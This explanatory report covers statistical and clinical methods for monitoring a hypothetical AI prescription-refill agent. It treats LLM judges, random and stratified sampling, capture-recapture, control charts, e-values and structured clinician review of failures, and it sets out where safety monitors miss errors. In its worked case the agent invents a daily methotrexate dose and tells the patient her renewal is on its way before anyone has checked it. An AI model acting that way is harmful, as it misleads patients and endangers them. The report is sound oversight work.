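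There are other reasons to be cautious about the 100%. Three-quarters of the patients had a problem, far more than one would expect among ordinary repeat-prescription conversations. The only clinician saw the model's output while assessing each patient, which may have influenced what he or she counted as a problem, an effect known as anchoring. To estimate this effect, Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient. Its answers varied so much between runs that they would have expected it to be right about whether a patient had a problem at most 87.8% of the time. By the clinician's assessment it was right 95.7% of the time, and they attribute the difference to anchoring. A reviewer who reads a judge's reason before reading the conversation could be influenced in the same way.

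### Adding fixed rules

Some errors are easier to find if the language model only extracts the facts and ordinary software makes the decision. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* tested this approach on 300 ambulance records of children in cardiac arrest. A language model extracted details such as the child's weight and the dose and time of each injection of epinephrine (adrenaline). Software then applied fixed rules based on clinical guidelines to detect overdoses, underdoses and delays. Clinicians needed more than ten minutes to review a two-page record, while the tool needed less than one minute.

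The paper gives inconsistent figures for how well the tool worked. Its abstract gives an accuracy of 97.9% for overdoses and 91.6% for delays, but its results table gives 85% and 94%. According to the table, the tool found 79% of the overdoses, while the language model deciding alone found 90%. The tool raised fewer false alarms, with 85% of its overdose flags correct, compared with 72% for the model alone. The paper's statistical comparison reports no case that the model alone got right and the tool got wrong, which can't be true if the model alone found more overdoses. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but if the table is right, the rules made the flags more accurate and caused the tool to miss more overdoses, which is a poor trade-off for a screen whose main purpose is to find rare dangers.

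Many events were missed because the model failed to extract a fact that the rules needed, for example because of unusual formatting. This happened in 22 of the 300 records. If a team used this design for the hypothetical agent, the model would extract the drug, dose and frequency from each message, and a rule would flag any daily methotrexate. A person should review any conversation in which the extraction failed, because a missing frequency caused the hypothetical error.

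Rules can also work alongside judges, so that either can flag a conversation. Ghafouri combined language-model judges with a rule-based checker that had access to the full patient record, and together they detected 97% of the inserted errors. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 logs from which Ghafouri had removed a laboratory check. Real failures are likely to be harder to find than inserted ones, because the designer of a test knows what kinds of error it contains and can write rules for them.

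### Setting the threshold and checking the judge

The judge at jAImes flagged 10.4% of conversations. At that rate, the hypothetical practices would have about 2,080 flagged conversations a month, which would take reviewers about 173 hours to read at five minutes each. A judge with the specificity from the NHS study would raise roughly 3,400 false alarms a month if nearly all the conversations were safe. A practice without enough reviewer time could raise the threshold for flagging, but more dangerous conversations would then go unreviewed. It could also keep a low threshold for a few severe hazards, such as methotrexate or suicidal thoughts, and a higher one for everything else.

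A judge's accuracy can change when a supplier updates the model, the team rewrites the rubric or clinical guidelines change, even if the number of flags stays steady. At jAImes, the share of conversations rated good stayed between 86% and 90% from month to month, but the judge may have been missing the same kinds of error throughout.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* recommends regularly running the judge on a fixed set of cases with known answers and raising an alert if its performance moves more than 5% from the original level. It also suggests recalibrating the judge periodically, such as every quarter. The hypothetical practices could build the set from real conversations, changing "weekly" to "daily" in some of them, and add every dangerous conversation that the judge had missed. These tests would quickly show if the judge had stopped detecting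 methotrexate errors. The practices would still need the random sample to find errors that nobody had thought to include in the set.

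## How many logs must be reviewed, and what can the count show?

A team can estimate how many unsafe conversations the screen missed by reviewing a random sample of the conversations it passed, like the sample at jAImes. Suppose screening flags 1,000 of the hypothetical agent's 20,000 conversations in one month, and reviewers read all 1,000 and confirm that 30 were unsafe.

### Why flagged cases give no rate

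The 30 cases are 3% of the flagged conversations, which shows only that 97% of the flags were false alarms. They are also 0.15% of all conversations, but this is the agent's true rate only if the screen missed nothing. There were about 33 unsafe conversations that month if the screen caught 90% of them, but 300 if it caught 10%. Reading the flagged conversations more carefully would not show how many cases the screen missed, because any it missed are among the 19,000 conversations it did not flag.

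In the audit of the chatbot Ash, the failure rate depends heavily on the denominator. *Beyond Simulations* divides the three conversations in which Ash failed to give crisis resources by the 800 that the judge flagged, and reports 0.38%. Dividing by the 80 conversations in which clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm gives 3.75%, and dividing by all 20,000 gives 0.015%.

### Estimating what the screen missed

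The hypothetical practices therefore also draw 400 conversations at random from the 19,000 unflagged ones. Reviewers find two of them unsafe, or 0.5%. Software should draw the sample from the whole month's list, because the first 400 conversations might all come from one week or one practice. Reviewers should read the sample mixed in with the flagged conversations, without knowing which is which, because they may read less carefully if they know a conversation wasn't flagged.

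Two cases are too few for the textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It would run from −0.2% to 1.2%, and a negative share is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a share p found in n conversations, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.005 and n = 400, the middle of the interval is 0.97% and the margin is 0.83 percentage points, so the limits are about 0.14% and 1.8%.

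| Step | If the share is at its lower limit | Best estimate | If the share is at its upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of the unflagged group | 0.137% | 0.5% | 1.805% |
| Missed cases (share × 19,000) | 26 | 95 | 343 |
| All unsafe conversations (missed + 30) | 56 | 125 | 373 |
| Share found by screening (30 ÷ all) | 54% | 24% | 8% |

Screening probably found about a quarter of the unsafe conversations, and it missed nearly half even at the favourable end of the estimated range. The agent's estimated rate of unsafe conversations is 125 in 20,000, or about 0.6%, which is about four times the 0.15% obtained by counting only the flagged cases. These figures assume the reviewers judged every conversation correctly. If they overlooked some unsafe ones, the true number is higher.

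At five minutes each, the 400 reviews take about 33 hours. Reviewing 2,000 would take about 167 hours. If the practices found ten of those unsafe, the estimate would still be 95 missed cases, but the interval would narrow to between 52 and 174. They could instead combine five monthly samples of 400 if the agent, the screen and the patients stayed much the same, but averaging the months could obscure a fault that lasted only one month.

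### When the sample contains no unsafe conversations

Suppose all 400 conversations had been safe. If a share p of the unflagged group is unsafe, the probability that n randomly drawn conversations are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 400 safe conversations the limit is 0.75%, so the screen could still have missed up to about 140 unsafe conversations that month.

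To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations are unsafe, the practices would have to review 30,000 conversations and find no unsafe cases. That is more than the hypothetical agent handles in a month, and would take about 2,500 hours to read. Even if the claim were true, with a real rate of 1 in 20,000, they would have only a 22% chance of finding no unsafe cases in 30,000 reviews. If they found one unsafe case, they would need about 47,000 reviews in total, with no others, to support the same claim.

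A large sample can also mislead when it contains few high-risk conversations. The Ash audit's upper limit of 0.5% came from 600 random conversations, but only six of them involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash gave crisis resources in all six, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% among people in crisis. The judge also flagged all six, so its measured sensitivity was 100%, with an interval that extends down to 54%. *Beyond Simulations* acknowledges that such a sample may miss rare but serious failures.

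The hypothetical practices have the same problem with methotrexate. If 100 of the 20,000 conversations concern the drug, a random sample of 400 will contain about two of them.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

In stratified sampling, a team divides the conversations into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. It can then review more conversations from groups where it expects more danger, or from groups too small to show up in an ordinary sample. Suppose the practices divide the 19,000 unflagged conversations by drug risk and language, and this time find five unsafe ones.

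| Group | Unflagged | Reviewed | Unsafe | Conversations that each review represents | Estimated missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk drugs, such as methotrexate | 1,000 | 200 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Other drugs, not in English | 2,000 | 100 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Other drugs, in English | 16,000 | 100 | 0 | 160 | 0 |

Weighting each case by the number of conversations it represents gives 40 missed cases, or 0.2%. This corrects for the reviewers deliberately reading a much larger share of the dangerous group than of the rest. The raw rate of five in 400, or 1.25%, would wrongly imply about 240 missed cases.

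By sampling small groups heavily, the practices would learn more about high-risk drugs, but their overall estimate would be less precise. One unsafe conversation in the last group would have added 160 missed cases to the estimate, and by the rule of three, its 100 safe reviews are consistent with as many as 480. By a standard formula for effective sample size, these 400 reviews estimate the overall rate only about as precisely as 140 simple random ones.

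A team that mainly wants the total can sample each group in proportion to its size. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, recommend this because nobody knows in advance which group will vary most. Within each group, they favour cases with a higher risk score and reweight the results to correct for this. When they checked 100 cases from a set of handwritten digits, random sampling had about nine times the squared error of their method. On another set of digits, favouring risky cases without dividing them into groups worked better. They tested classification models, not agents, and the gain depends on how well the risk score predicts real errors.

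Pinterest has used a similar design every day for more than a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. A risk score raises an item's chance of selection but does not determine whether the item breaks the rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Every item has some chance of selection, even without a score. Analysts can break down one daily sample by country or type of page without drawing another. The hypothetical practices could do the same by language, age or practice if they recorded each conversation's chance of selection.

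Favouring flagged logs for review helps less when errors are very rare. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) set a target of 25 flagged and 25 unflagged agent logs from each of several tests. The researchers still struggled to reach 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the automated screen's sensitivity had wide uncertainty intervals.

### Two channels that find the same errors

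A team with two separate ways of finding errors can use the overlap between them to estimate the total number of errors, including those that both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. Suppose pharmacists at the hypothetical practices report 20 unsafe conversations that month, and six of these are among the 30 that screening found. Screening found 30% of the pharmacists' cases. If it also found 30% of all unsafe conversations, the estimated total is 100.

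*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses an equivalent calculation for deaths in official and church records. The number missing from both is b × c ÷ a, where a is the number of cases in both sources, and b and c are the numbers in only one. For the practices, this gives 24 × 14 ÷ 6 = 56 missing cases, in addition to the 44 they know about. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses Chapman's formula, which reduces the bias from small samples. For the practices, it gives a total of (31 × 21 ÷ 7) − 1 = 92 cases, with an interval from 46 to 138.

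Capture-recapture can show how few of the actual cases a reporting system contains. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, a French study of kidney injuries caused by drugs, estimated that the national database of reported side effects contained 6.1% of cases, while the researchers' own patient cohort contained 75%.

These estimates assume that the channels are independent, so that a case caught by one is no more or less likely to be caught by the other. But an error that is obvious to a pharmacist is probably obvious to the judge too. Suppose 60 of the month's 125 unsafe conversations contain obvious errors, and each channel independently catches half of them. Each channel then has 30 cases, with 15 in common, so the estimated total is 60. The estimate omits the other 65 conversations, whose errors are too subtle for either channel to recognise.

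Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. If screening covered mostly messages and pharmacists saw only drafts, the two might have only one case in common, and the simple formula would give a total of 600.

According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, independence cannot be tested directly. In Bohol, the researchers merged two official sources that depended heavily on each other into one. Adding a third channel also helps, because a statistical model can then allow for dependence between pairs of channels, as in *Under-reporting of pertussis in Ontario*. The random sample is a simpler option for the hypothetical practices, since a random draw cannot depend on what the screen flagged or the pharmacists noticed. Capture-recapture is most useful to them as a low-effort check on the estimate from that sample.

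### Correcting a judge's counts

If a team knows how often its judge is wrong, it can try to correct the number of flags without reading them all. The usual method is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives from the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

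In the worked example, the screen flagged 5% of conversations, with an estimated sensitivity of 24% and a specificity of 95.1%. The formula gives an unsafe rate of about 0.6%, as expected, because these error rates came from the same month. Suppose the practices reuse them the next month without reviewing any conversations. The corrected number of unsafe conversations would be about 390 if the screen flagged 1,050 and about −140 if it flagged 950. Chance alone could easily move the number of flags by 50 in either direction.

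The formula fails here because the screen is weak and unsafe conversations are rare. Its denominator is only 0.19, so it multiplies every fluctuation by about five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. The correction is much steadier for a judge like the one in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which decided whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. The judge's sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97%, so the denominator was 0.84.

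When an event is rare, false alarms distort its measured rate more than missed cases do. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a rule, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of the others produces about as many false detections as real ones. They correct their published figure only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or when the judge's bias could be mistaken for a real trend. They estimate the error rates from the same kind of random sample as the main figure.

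If a judge misses most errors, no correction can turn its count of zero into a useful estimate of the error rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions, concludes that a flag rate near zero from such a judge provides almost no information about the true rate.

### Watching the rate over time

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. The standard limits are three standard deviations above and below the average. If each monthly sample of 400 conversations had an average of two unsafe ones, the limits would be −2.2 and 6.2. A count can't be negative, so the chart could never signal an improvement. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* describes this as one of the problems with rare events. The chart would also be slow to signal harm. If the unsafe rate doubled, only about one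 month in nine would have the at least seven unsafe conversations needed to cross the upper limit.

A g chart instead plots the number of cases between one event and the next. If 0.5% of conversations are unsafe, reviewers would read about 200 sampled conversations for each unsafe one. The next unsafe conversation would turn up within 40 by chance about 18% of the time, but three gaps that short in a row would occur only 0.6% of the time. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* points out that a g chart does not start afresh each month, so it may reveal a change sooner. In an example in *The SQUIRE (Standards for QUality Improvement Reporting Excellence) guidelines*, a hospital team used a g chart to track the days between catheter infections.

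A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up excesses that would each be too small to cause concern. Each month, the hypothetical practices could subtract three from the count and add the result to a running total that never falls below zero. They would raise an alarm when the total exceeds three. Counts of 4, 4 and 5 would take the total to 1, 2 and 4, and trigger an alarm in the third month. On average, this chart would detect a doubling of the rate after about four months, compared with nine for the standard chart, but it would raise a false alarm about every seven years instead of every 18.

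None of these charts can show whether a change in the count comes from the agent or from its patients. If the practices took over a rheumatology clinic, more patients would be taking methotrexate, and the count might rise even though the agent had not changed. *Time-series and risk-adjusted control charts* (Groves, Brennan and Matheny, 2013) recommends adjusting such charts for differences between patients.

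### False alarms from repeated looks

In the position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that health services should go beyond control charts, which they class as heuristics, and use formal tests with stated error rates. A team would decide in advance how large a decline matters, then test whether performance has fallen by more than that since deployment, or below a fixed minimum. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. It covers predictive models and explicitly excludes language models and agents, though the statistical problem is similar once reviewers have judged each conversation safe or unsafe.

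An ordinary test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the practices test a fresh sample every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. With separate monthly tests for ten patient groups, they should expect about six false alarms a year. Clinical trials face the same problem when researchers check the results before the end. Group sequential tests solve it by scheduling the checks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each check than a single test would.

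Tests based on e-values need no schedule, as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains. They keep a running score of the evidence that the agent is less safe than required. Suppose the practices accept an unsafe rate of 0.5% and want to detect a rise to 1.5%. The score starts at 1. Each unsafe conversation is three times as likely under the higher rate, so it multiplies the score by 3, and each safe one multiplies it by 0.985 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.99. The alarm is set at 20. If the true rate is no higher than 0.5%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. After 400 conversations, the score is 0.16 if two were unsafe, 14 if six were, and 41 if seven were, which is enough to trigger the alarm.

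This freedom may reduce the power to detect a real change. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) finds that the difference in power between e-values and group sequential tests depends on how often researchers look, and that e-values have more power under continuous monitoring. A long safe period also pushes the score so low that a later decline in safety would take months to appear. E-detectors, a related method, are designed to detect such changes while limiting how often false alarms occur on average.

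The guarantees hold only if the data meet the test's assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) ran e-detectors on real forecasting data, and they raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold. The paper recommends first counting how often an alarm fires on data known to be sound. The hypothetical practices could do this by running the test on past months in which they had found no decline. They would also need to decide what happens after an alarm, since the damage in that study came from the automatic response to alarms.

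### Is the review budget too small?

Clinicians may not be able to review enough conversations for these tests to work. Dolin and colleagues call the scarcity of expert verdicts an open problem. With 400 reviews a month, a test at the 5% level would detect a doubling of the unsafe rate from 0.5% to 1% only about a fifth of the time. A report that "no significant decline was found" would therefore be very weak evidence of safety.

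Part of the answer is for the practices to require the upper limit of the estimate to fall below a set level before they approve the agent, instead of assuming that it is acceptable until a test shows otherwise. If that level is 1% of unflagged conversations, two unsafe cases in 400 do not meet it, because the upper limit is 1.8%, but ten in 2,000 meet it, because the upper limit is 0.92%. A small sample then makes the agent harder to approve. Using the upper limit is also safer in a risk rating.

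Combining clinicians' verdicts with the judge's can also give a more precise estimate from the same number of clinician reviews. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) develops one way to do this, prediction-powered inference, for clinical monitoring. A team starts with the rate that clinicians found in a random sample, then adjusts it for any difference between the share the judge flags in that sample and the share it flags overall. A poor judge adds little precision, but the clinicians' verdicts keep its errors from biasing the result. Reading every flagged conversation and sampling the rest, as in the worked example, has a similar effect.

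Small monthly samples also add up. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014) reviewed 20 random records a month at a 650-bed hospital, for a total of 960 over four years (*Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*).

Random sampling cannot show, on any realistic budget, that a rare and deadly error happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. When software can find the relevant conversations by a drug's name, the practices can read all of them instead. Reading the 100 methotrexate conversations each month would take about eight hours. If the practices found no unsafe conversations in a year, they could claim that fewer than 1 in 400 methotrexate conversations are unsafe.

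## How do clinicians decide what went wrong in a case?

The counts so far depend on reviewers judging each conversation correctly, but reviewers of medical records often disagree, and knowing how a case ended can change their verdict. Mui and colleagues propose a fixed procedure for reviewing AI failures, based on the morbidity and mortality conference. At these conferences, surgeons go over deaths and complications to find out what their department should change, without blaming individuals.

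### The methotrexate case under review

Suppose screening has flagged the hypothetical conversation because the pharmacist changed "daily" to "weekly". The reviewer first saves the evidence, including what the pharmacist saw on her screen if possible, before a software update or retention limit removes it. The reviewer then rebuilds the timeline, from the search that returned no frequency to the clinician's approval of the corrected draft.

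Next she writes down what a safe output would have been, because reviewers who have different safe outputs in mind will disagree about whether the actual output was unsafe. Here the agent should have drafted nothing and told the practice that the frequency was missing. A draft for once a week would not have counted as safe, because the agent would still have guessed the frequency.

After rating the potential harm, the reviewer has to find out what stopped the error. The log shows that the pharmacist caught it, but not how. If the pharmacist compares every draft with the patient's earlier prescriptions, a routine check worked. If she just happened to remember this patient, the practice was lucky, and a similar error could reach another patient.

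The last step is to assign causes. In the process Mui and colleagues describe, reviewers trace where the risk entered and how it spread, from the patient's data through the output and the screen to what people did next, rather than choosing between blaming the software and blaming the clinician. In this case, somebody had left the frequency off the medication list, the agent filled in a daily dose for a weekly drug, and no software check stopped it. The agent also told the patient that her renewal was on its way before anyone had checked it. Mui and colleagues call the process "blame-free but not accountability-free", and each review ends with a corrective action, a person responsible for it and a deadline.

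### The AI Morbidity and Mortality framework

Mui and colleagues divide the documentation between the clinician who reports the event and an investigator. The clinician fills in 12 fields: a title, the source of the report, the setting, the AI tool, the user's role, the clinical context, the input, the output, the expected safe output, the observed failure, the potential harm, and literature that supports the judgement. The investigator then adds details a busy clinician can't be expected to know, such as the tool's approved use, version and settings, the origin of its data, and whether existing monitoring should have detected the event. If a log or version number is missing, the reviewers continue and record the gap as a weakness that may itself need correcting.

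Someone reviewing logs would fill in this form in a different order, because the log supplies many of the investigator's details at once and somebody then has to ask the clinician for the rest. The form also needs an extra line for near misses. Mui and colleagues want reviewers to record the action people took, but none of the 12 fields is reserved for that or for what stopped the error.

Reviewers then classify the event using a chain of four links. In this chain, "trigger" means the condition that exposed a weakness, not a pattern that marks a conversation for review. The table compares the paper's constructed methotrexate case with the hypothetical near miss.

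| Link | Constructed case | Hypothetical near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: what exposed the weakness | Incomplete outside records and a pill bottle that said "daily" | A medication list with no frequency |
| Mechanism: how the risk arose | The model deferred to the bottle and did not recognise a well-known hazard | The agent supplied a frequency that no source contained |
| Clinical pathway: how it affected care | An inappropriate recommendation, with severe harm possible if the clinician accepted it | A wrong draft, which the pharmacist corrected |
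| Corrective action | A fixed check on the frequency, a step to verify the patient's medicines, pharmacist review of high-risk refills | A fixed check on the frequency, and no draft when the frequency is missing |

Both cases involve the same wrong dose, but the mechanisms differ. Instructing the model to treat pill bottles as unreliable might prevent the first error but would not prevent the second. The hypothetical practices already had pharmacist review, one of the paper's corrective actions.

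Mui and colleagues tried the classification on the methotrexate case and four others. Those four involved an antibiotic that interacts with warfarin, a child's antibiotic with no weight-based dose, a contraceptive pill for a woman who had had a blood clot, and surgery on a patient who took long-term steroids. Two clinicians classified each case on all four links and agreed on all 20 classifications.

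This result is weak evidence of how the framework would perform in a clinic. The two raters, Basu and Mui, are authors of the paper. The cases came from prompting language models, although the forms give "clinician report" as the source, and each contains an error that published guidance plainly identifies. None involves a message to a patient. The raters did not have to decide whether a case was unsafe or how severe the harm could have been, the questions on which reviewers disagree most. They also wrote their classifications in free text, and the paper does not explain how similar two classifications had to be to count as agreement.

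Five cases would be too few even with outside raters. Agreement on all five is statistically compatible with a true agreement rate of only about 55%. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework prospectively, and that its reliability needs testing across reviewers, institutions and AI tools.

### Rating harm that did not happen

The scale used with the Global Trigger Tool runs from A (circumstances that could lead to an error) to I (an error that may have contributed to a death). It grades what happened, so the hypothetical methotrexate draft, which never reached the patient, gets the same B as one with a misspelt instruction. Reviewers therefore need a second rating for what could have happened. Mui and colleagues define potential harm as the harm that could plausibly have followed if somebody had acted on the output, so the rating isn't lower because the pharmacist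 caught the error.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of AI advice on medical consultations, rates potential harm as mild, moderate or severe, based on a WHO scale. It rates omissions as well as harmful actions, so a missing warning can rank as high as a wrong dose.

In their review of AI advice at Penda Health, Agweyu and colleagues had physicians rate the severity and likelihood of potential harm separately. The physicians found safety concerns in the clinicians' own initial notes for 547 patients. They rated the potential harm as severe or life-threatening in 25% of these, but as certain to occur in only 7.7%, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

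Reviewers also have to agree on which outcome they are rating. For daily methotrexate, the worst credible outcome is death. If the pharmacist had missed the error, the most likely outcome may still have been no harm, because the clinician or the dispensing pharmacist might have caught it, or the patient might have noticed that her label had changed. One reviewer could write "death" and another "no harm" while agreeing on every fact. They should record both outcomes and name the steps that lead to the worst one, since almost any mistake can end in death if enough else goes wrong.

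Preventability is separate from severity. A first allergic reaction to a drug can be fatal even though nobody could have foreseen it, while a misspelt instruction is easy to prevent and usually harmless. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, count an adverse event as preventable if, in retrospect, certain measures could have prevented it. By that standard nearly every software error is preventable, because somebody could have written a rule against it. It is more useful for reviewers to name the control that should have stopped the error and note whether anyone could reasonably have thought of that control beforehand.

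Scales can make such judgements look more exact than they are. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, a systematic review, found six studies that used a six-point scale to rate whether care had caused an event. Some counted care as the cause at a score of two or more and others required at least four, so the same ratings could produce different counts of adverse events.

### How often reviewers agree

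Klein and colleagues had a hospital committee in Maastricht review 50 records of patients who had died, without seeing the verdicts it had reached on the same records some years earlier. The committee found an adverse event both times in 22 records and neither time in 19, so its verdicts matched in 41 of the 50 (82%).

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The committee had found adverse events in 25 records in the first round and in 28 in the second. If it had handed out those verdicts at random, both rounds would have said yes in 28% of records and no in 22%, which makes 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the reviewers covered:

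kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

The committee was much less consistent about whether an adverse event had been preventable, with a kappa of 0.32. Kappa fell to 0.03 when a different doctor presented the case the second time, although with so few cases the true value could be as high as 0.55. The committee called nine events preventable in both rounds, and it named the same cause both times for 78% of them.

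Better forms may not resolve disagreement between clinicians. *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* compared three instruments for judging whether harm from a drug was preventable. The instruments produced almost the same ratings (kappas of 0.88 to 0.99), but clinicians using the same instrument agreed only moderately (0.53 to 0.55). Their agreement dropped to between 0.30 and 0.40 when they had to separate "definitely" from "probably" preventable. A team reviewing the hypothetical agent's logs would probably lose little by leaving out that distinction.

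### When reviewers know how the case ended

Outcome bias occurs when knowing the result of a decision changes how good a reviewer thinks the decision was. *Using case vignettes* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias by sending four written cases to 191 Dutch physicians, mostly from emergency departments. The care described in each case was the same for everyone, but physicians were randomly told that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. For three of the cases, the table shows the share of physicians who judged the care adequate.

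| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, in which a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. Plaum and colleagues also found hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. Physicians who knew that the patient with abdominal pain had done badly put the probability of a bad outcome at 32%, compared with 15% among physicians who were not told the outcome. More experienced physicians were no less biased.

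Reviewers can judge near misses too leniently because they all end well. In an experiment reported in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors marked trainee doctors who had failed to consider a second possible diagnosis. The average mark was 5.25 out of 10 when the patient came to harm and 6.26 when the patient recovered. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so on average the same oversight passed only when the patient recovered. Supervisors who marked the trainee again after writing feedback did not significantly change their scores.

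Both experiments concerned decisions made by people, and reviewers may judge software more harshly or more leniently. But a reviewer who knows the pharmacist caught the methotrexate error could easily rate it as less serious than it was.

### Making the verdicts more reliable

A team can hide the outcome by dividing the review into two stages. In the hypothetical case, the reviewer would first see the log only as far as the draft, and decide whether the draft was unsafe and how severe the harm could have been. She would then see the pharmacist's edit and judge what had stopped the error. The team should lock her first answers so that she can't revise them.

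Reviewers can also work without seeing each other's verdicts or the reference answer. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an oncologist judged whether a language model's errors were clinically significant. The oncologist saw the cases in random order, without patient identifiers or reference answers. But the same oncologist had written the reference answers and was the only reviewer, so the study could not show whether another specialist would have agreed.

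Having two people judge each case separately at least reveals disagreement. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, pairs of reviewers assessed the causes of bad outcomes in 369 cases. Their agreement (kappa) rose from between 0.14 and 0.33 to between 0.62 and 0.76 after they rated the cases again. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, two reviewers agreed on 30 of 35 records (a kappa of 0.59) and settled the other five after a closer look.

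Agreement reached through discussion may not extend beyond the people involved. Klein and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which discussion within pairs barely improved the reliability of reviews (kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.40). They suggest that their own committee did better because the same members discussed the cases both times. A pair can agree on a verdict that another pair would reject, so a team should keep the ratings from before the discussion and report agreement on those.

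Before rating real cases, reviewers rate calibration cases, which have agreed answers. Agweyu and colleagues trained 30 physicians in a half-day workshop and then had them rate 30 records that four of the study's authors had already scored. To pass, a physician's answers could differ from the reference by one step on up to half the questions, but never by two. On questions about harm, a one-step difference was not allowed if it crossed from moderate to severe. All 30 physicians passed, so the training may have worked well or the test may have been easy. A second physician later rated a random 10% of the cases without seeing the first one's scores.

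Large differences between reviewers remained. The physicians judged that 37 pieces of AI advice raised major safety concerns, and ten of the 37 came from one physician, who had read at most 120 of the 1,469 records. A later audit found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement. In most, the AI had failed to object to something already in the clinician's notes and had not recommended anything harmful itself. The hypothetical practices could detect a reviewer like this by comparing how often each reviewer gives the highest rating, provided they assign conversations at random.

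Reviewers may also be inclined to favor their employer, with a manufacturer's staff blaming a wrong draft on gaps in the practice's records and the practice's staff blaming the product. Mui and colleagues want the review body to be independent of the AI's developers and vendors, to answer to the institution's patient safety or quality committee, and to have authority to assign corrective actions to either side. They also want human reviewers to make the final classification, even if AI tools help sort the cases. At jAImes, the team was not fully independent, and no one checked one person's decisions to exclude cases.

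### Review in tiers

Two physicians can't read thousands of flagged conversations. Hospital researchers have long handled this problem by reviewing records in tiers. In all eight studies in *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, nurses screened the records and physicians judged only those that met certain criteria.

Hippocratic AI, a company whose voice agents phone patients, tested its agent, Polaris, with three tiers of review before deployment. The only evidence on how well this worked comes from the company. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) report 306,965 test interactions with 6,527 American clinicians, nearly all nurses, in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*. In the first tier, the clinicians talked to the agent and flagged anything that seemed unsafe. In the second, the company's specially trained nurses decided whether each concern was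 valid and how severe the harm could have been. In the third, physicians settled the complex cases.

Over four versions of the agent, the share of correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.58%. Advice with potential for minor harm fell from 1.89% to 0.08%, and advice with a risk of severe harm fell from 0.33% to 0.00%. The test can't establish the "complete elimination of severe harm risk" that Mukherjee and colleagues claim. The published margin of error implies that clinicians tested the final version in roughly 60,000 calls. By the rule of three, finding no severe errors in that many calls is compatible with a true rate of up to one in 20,000 calls, and the hypothetical agent has 20,000 conversations every month.

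The company's figures also differ between accounts. *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) reports 307,038 calls, 6,234 clinicians and a correct advice rate of 96.79% for the first version of Polaris. Mukherjee and colleagues report a rate of 93.23% for the same version. If the company regraded the old calls, the gap of more than three percentage points gives some idea of how much such rates depend on the grading.

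The higher tiers can correct false alarms but not errors that the first tier overlooked. If a nurse playing a patient doesn't notice a wrong dose, she flags nothing and nobody else reviews the call. Clinicians playing patients may also describe their symptoms more clearly than real patients do. Included Health, another company reporting on its own product, avoided both problems in a live pilot in 2025. Physicians, nurses and a pharmacist read all of its AI assistant's clinical interactions every day for seven weeks, and judged 96% of the responses they reviewed to be accurate. Few organisations could afford the staff to review every interaction over the long term.

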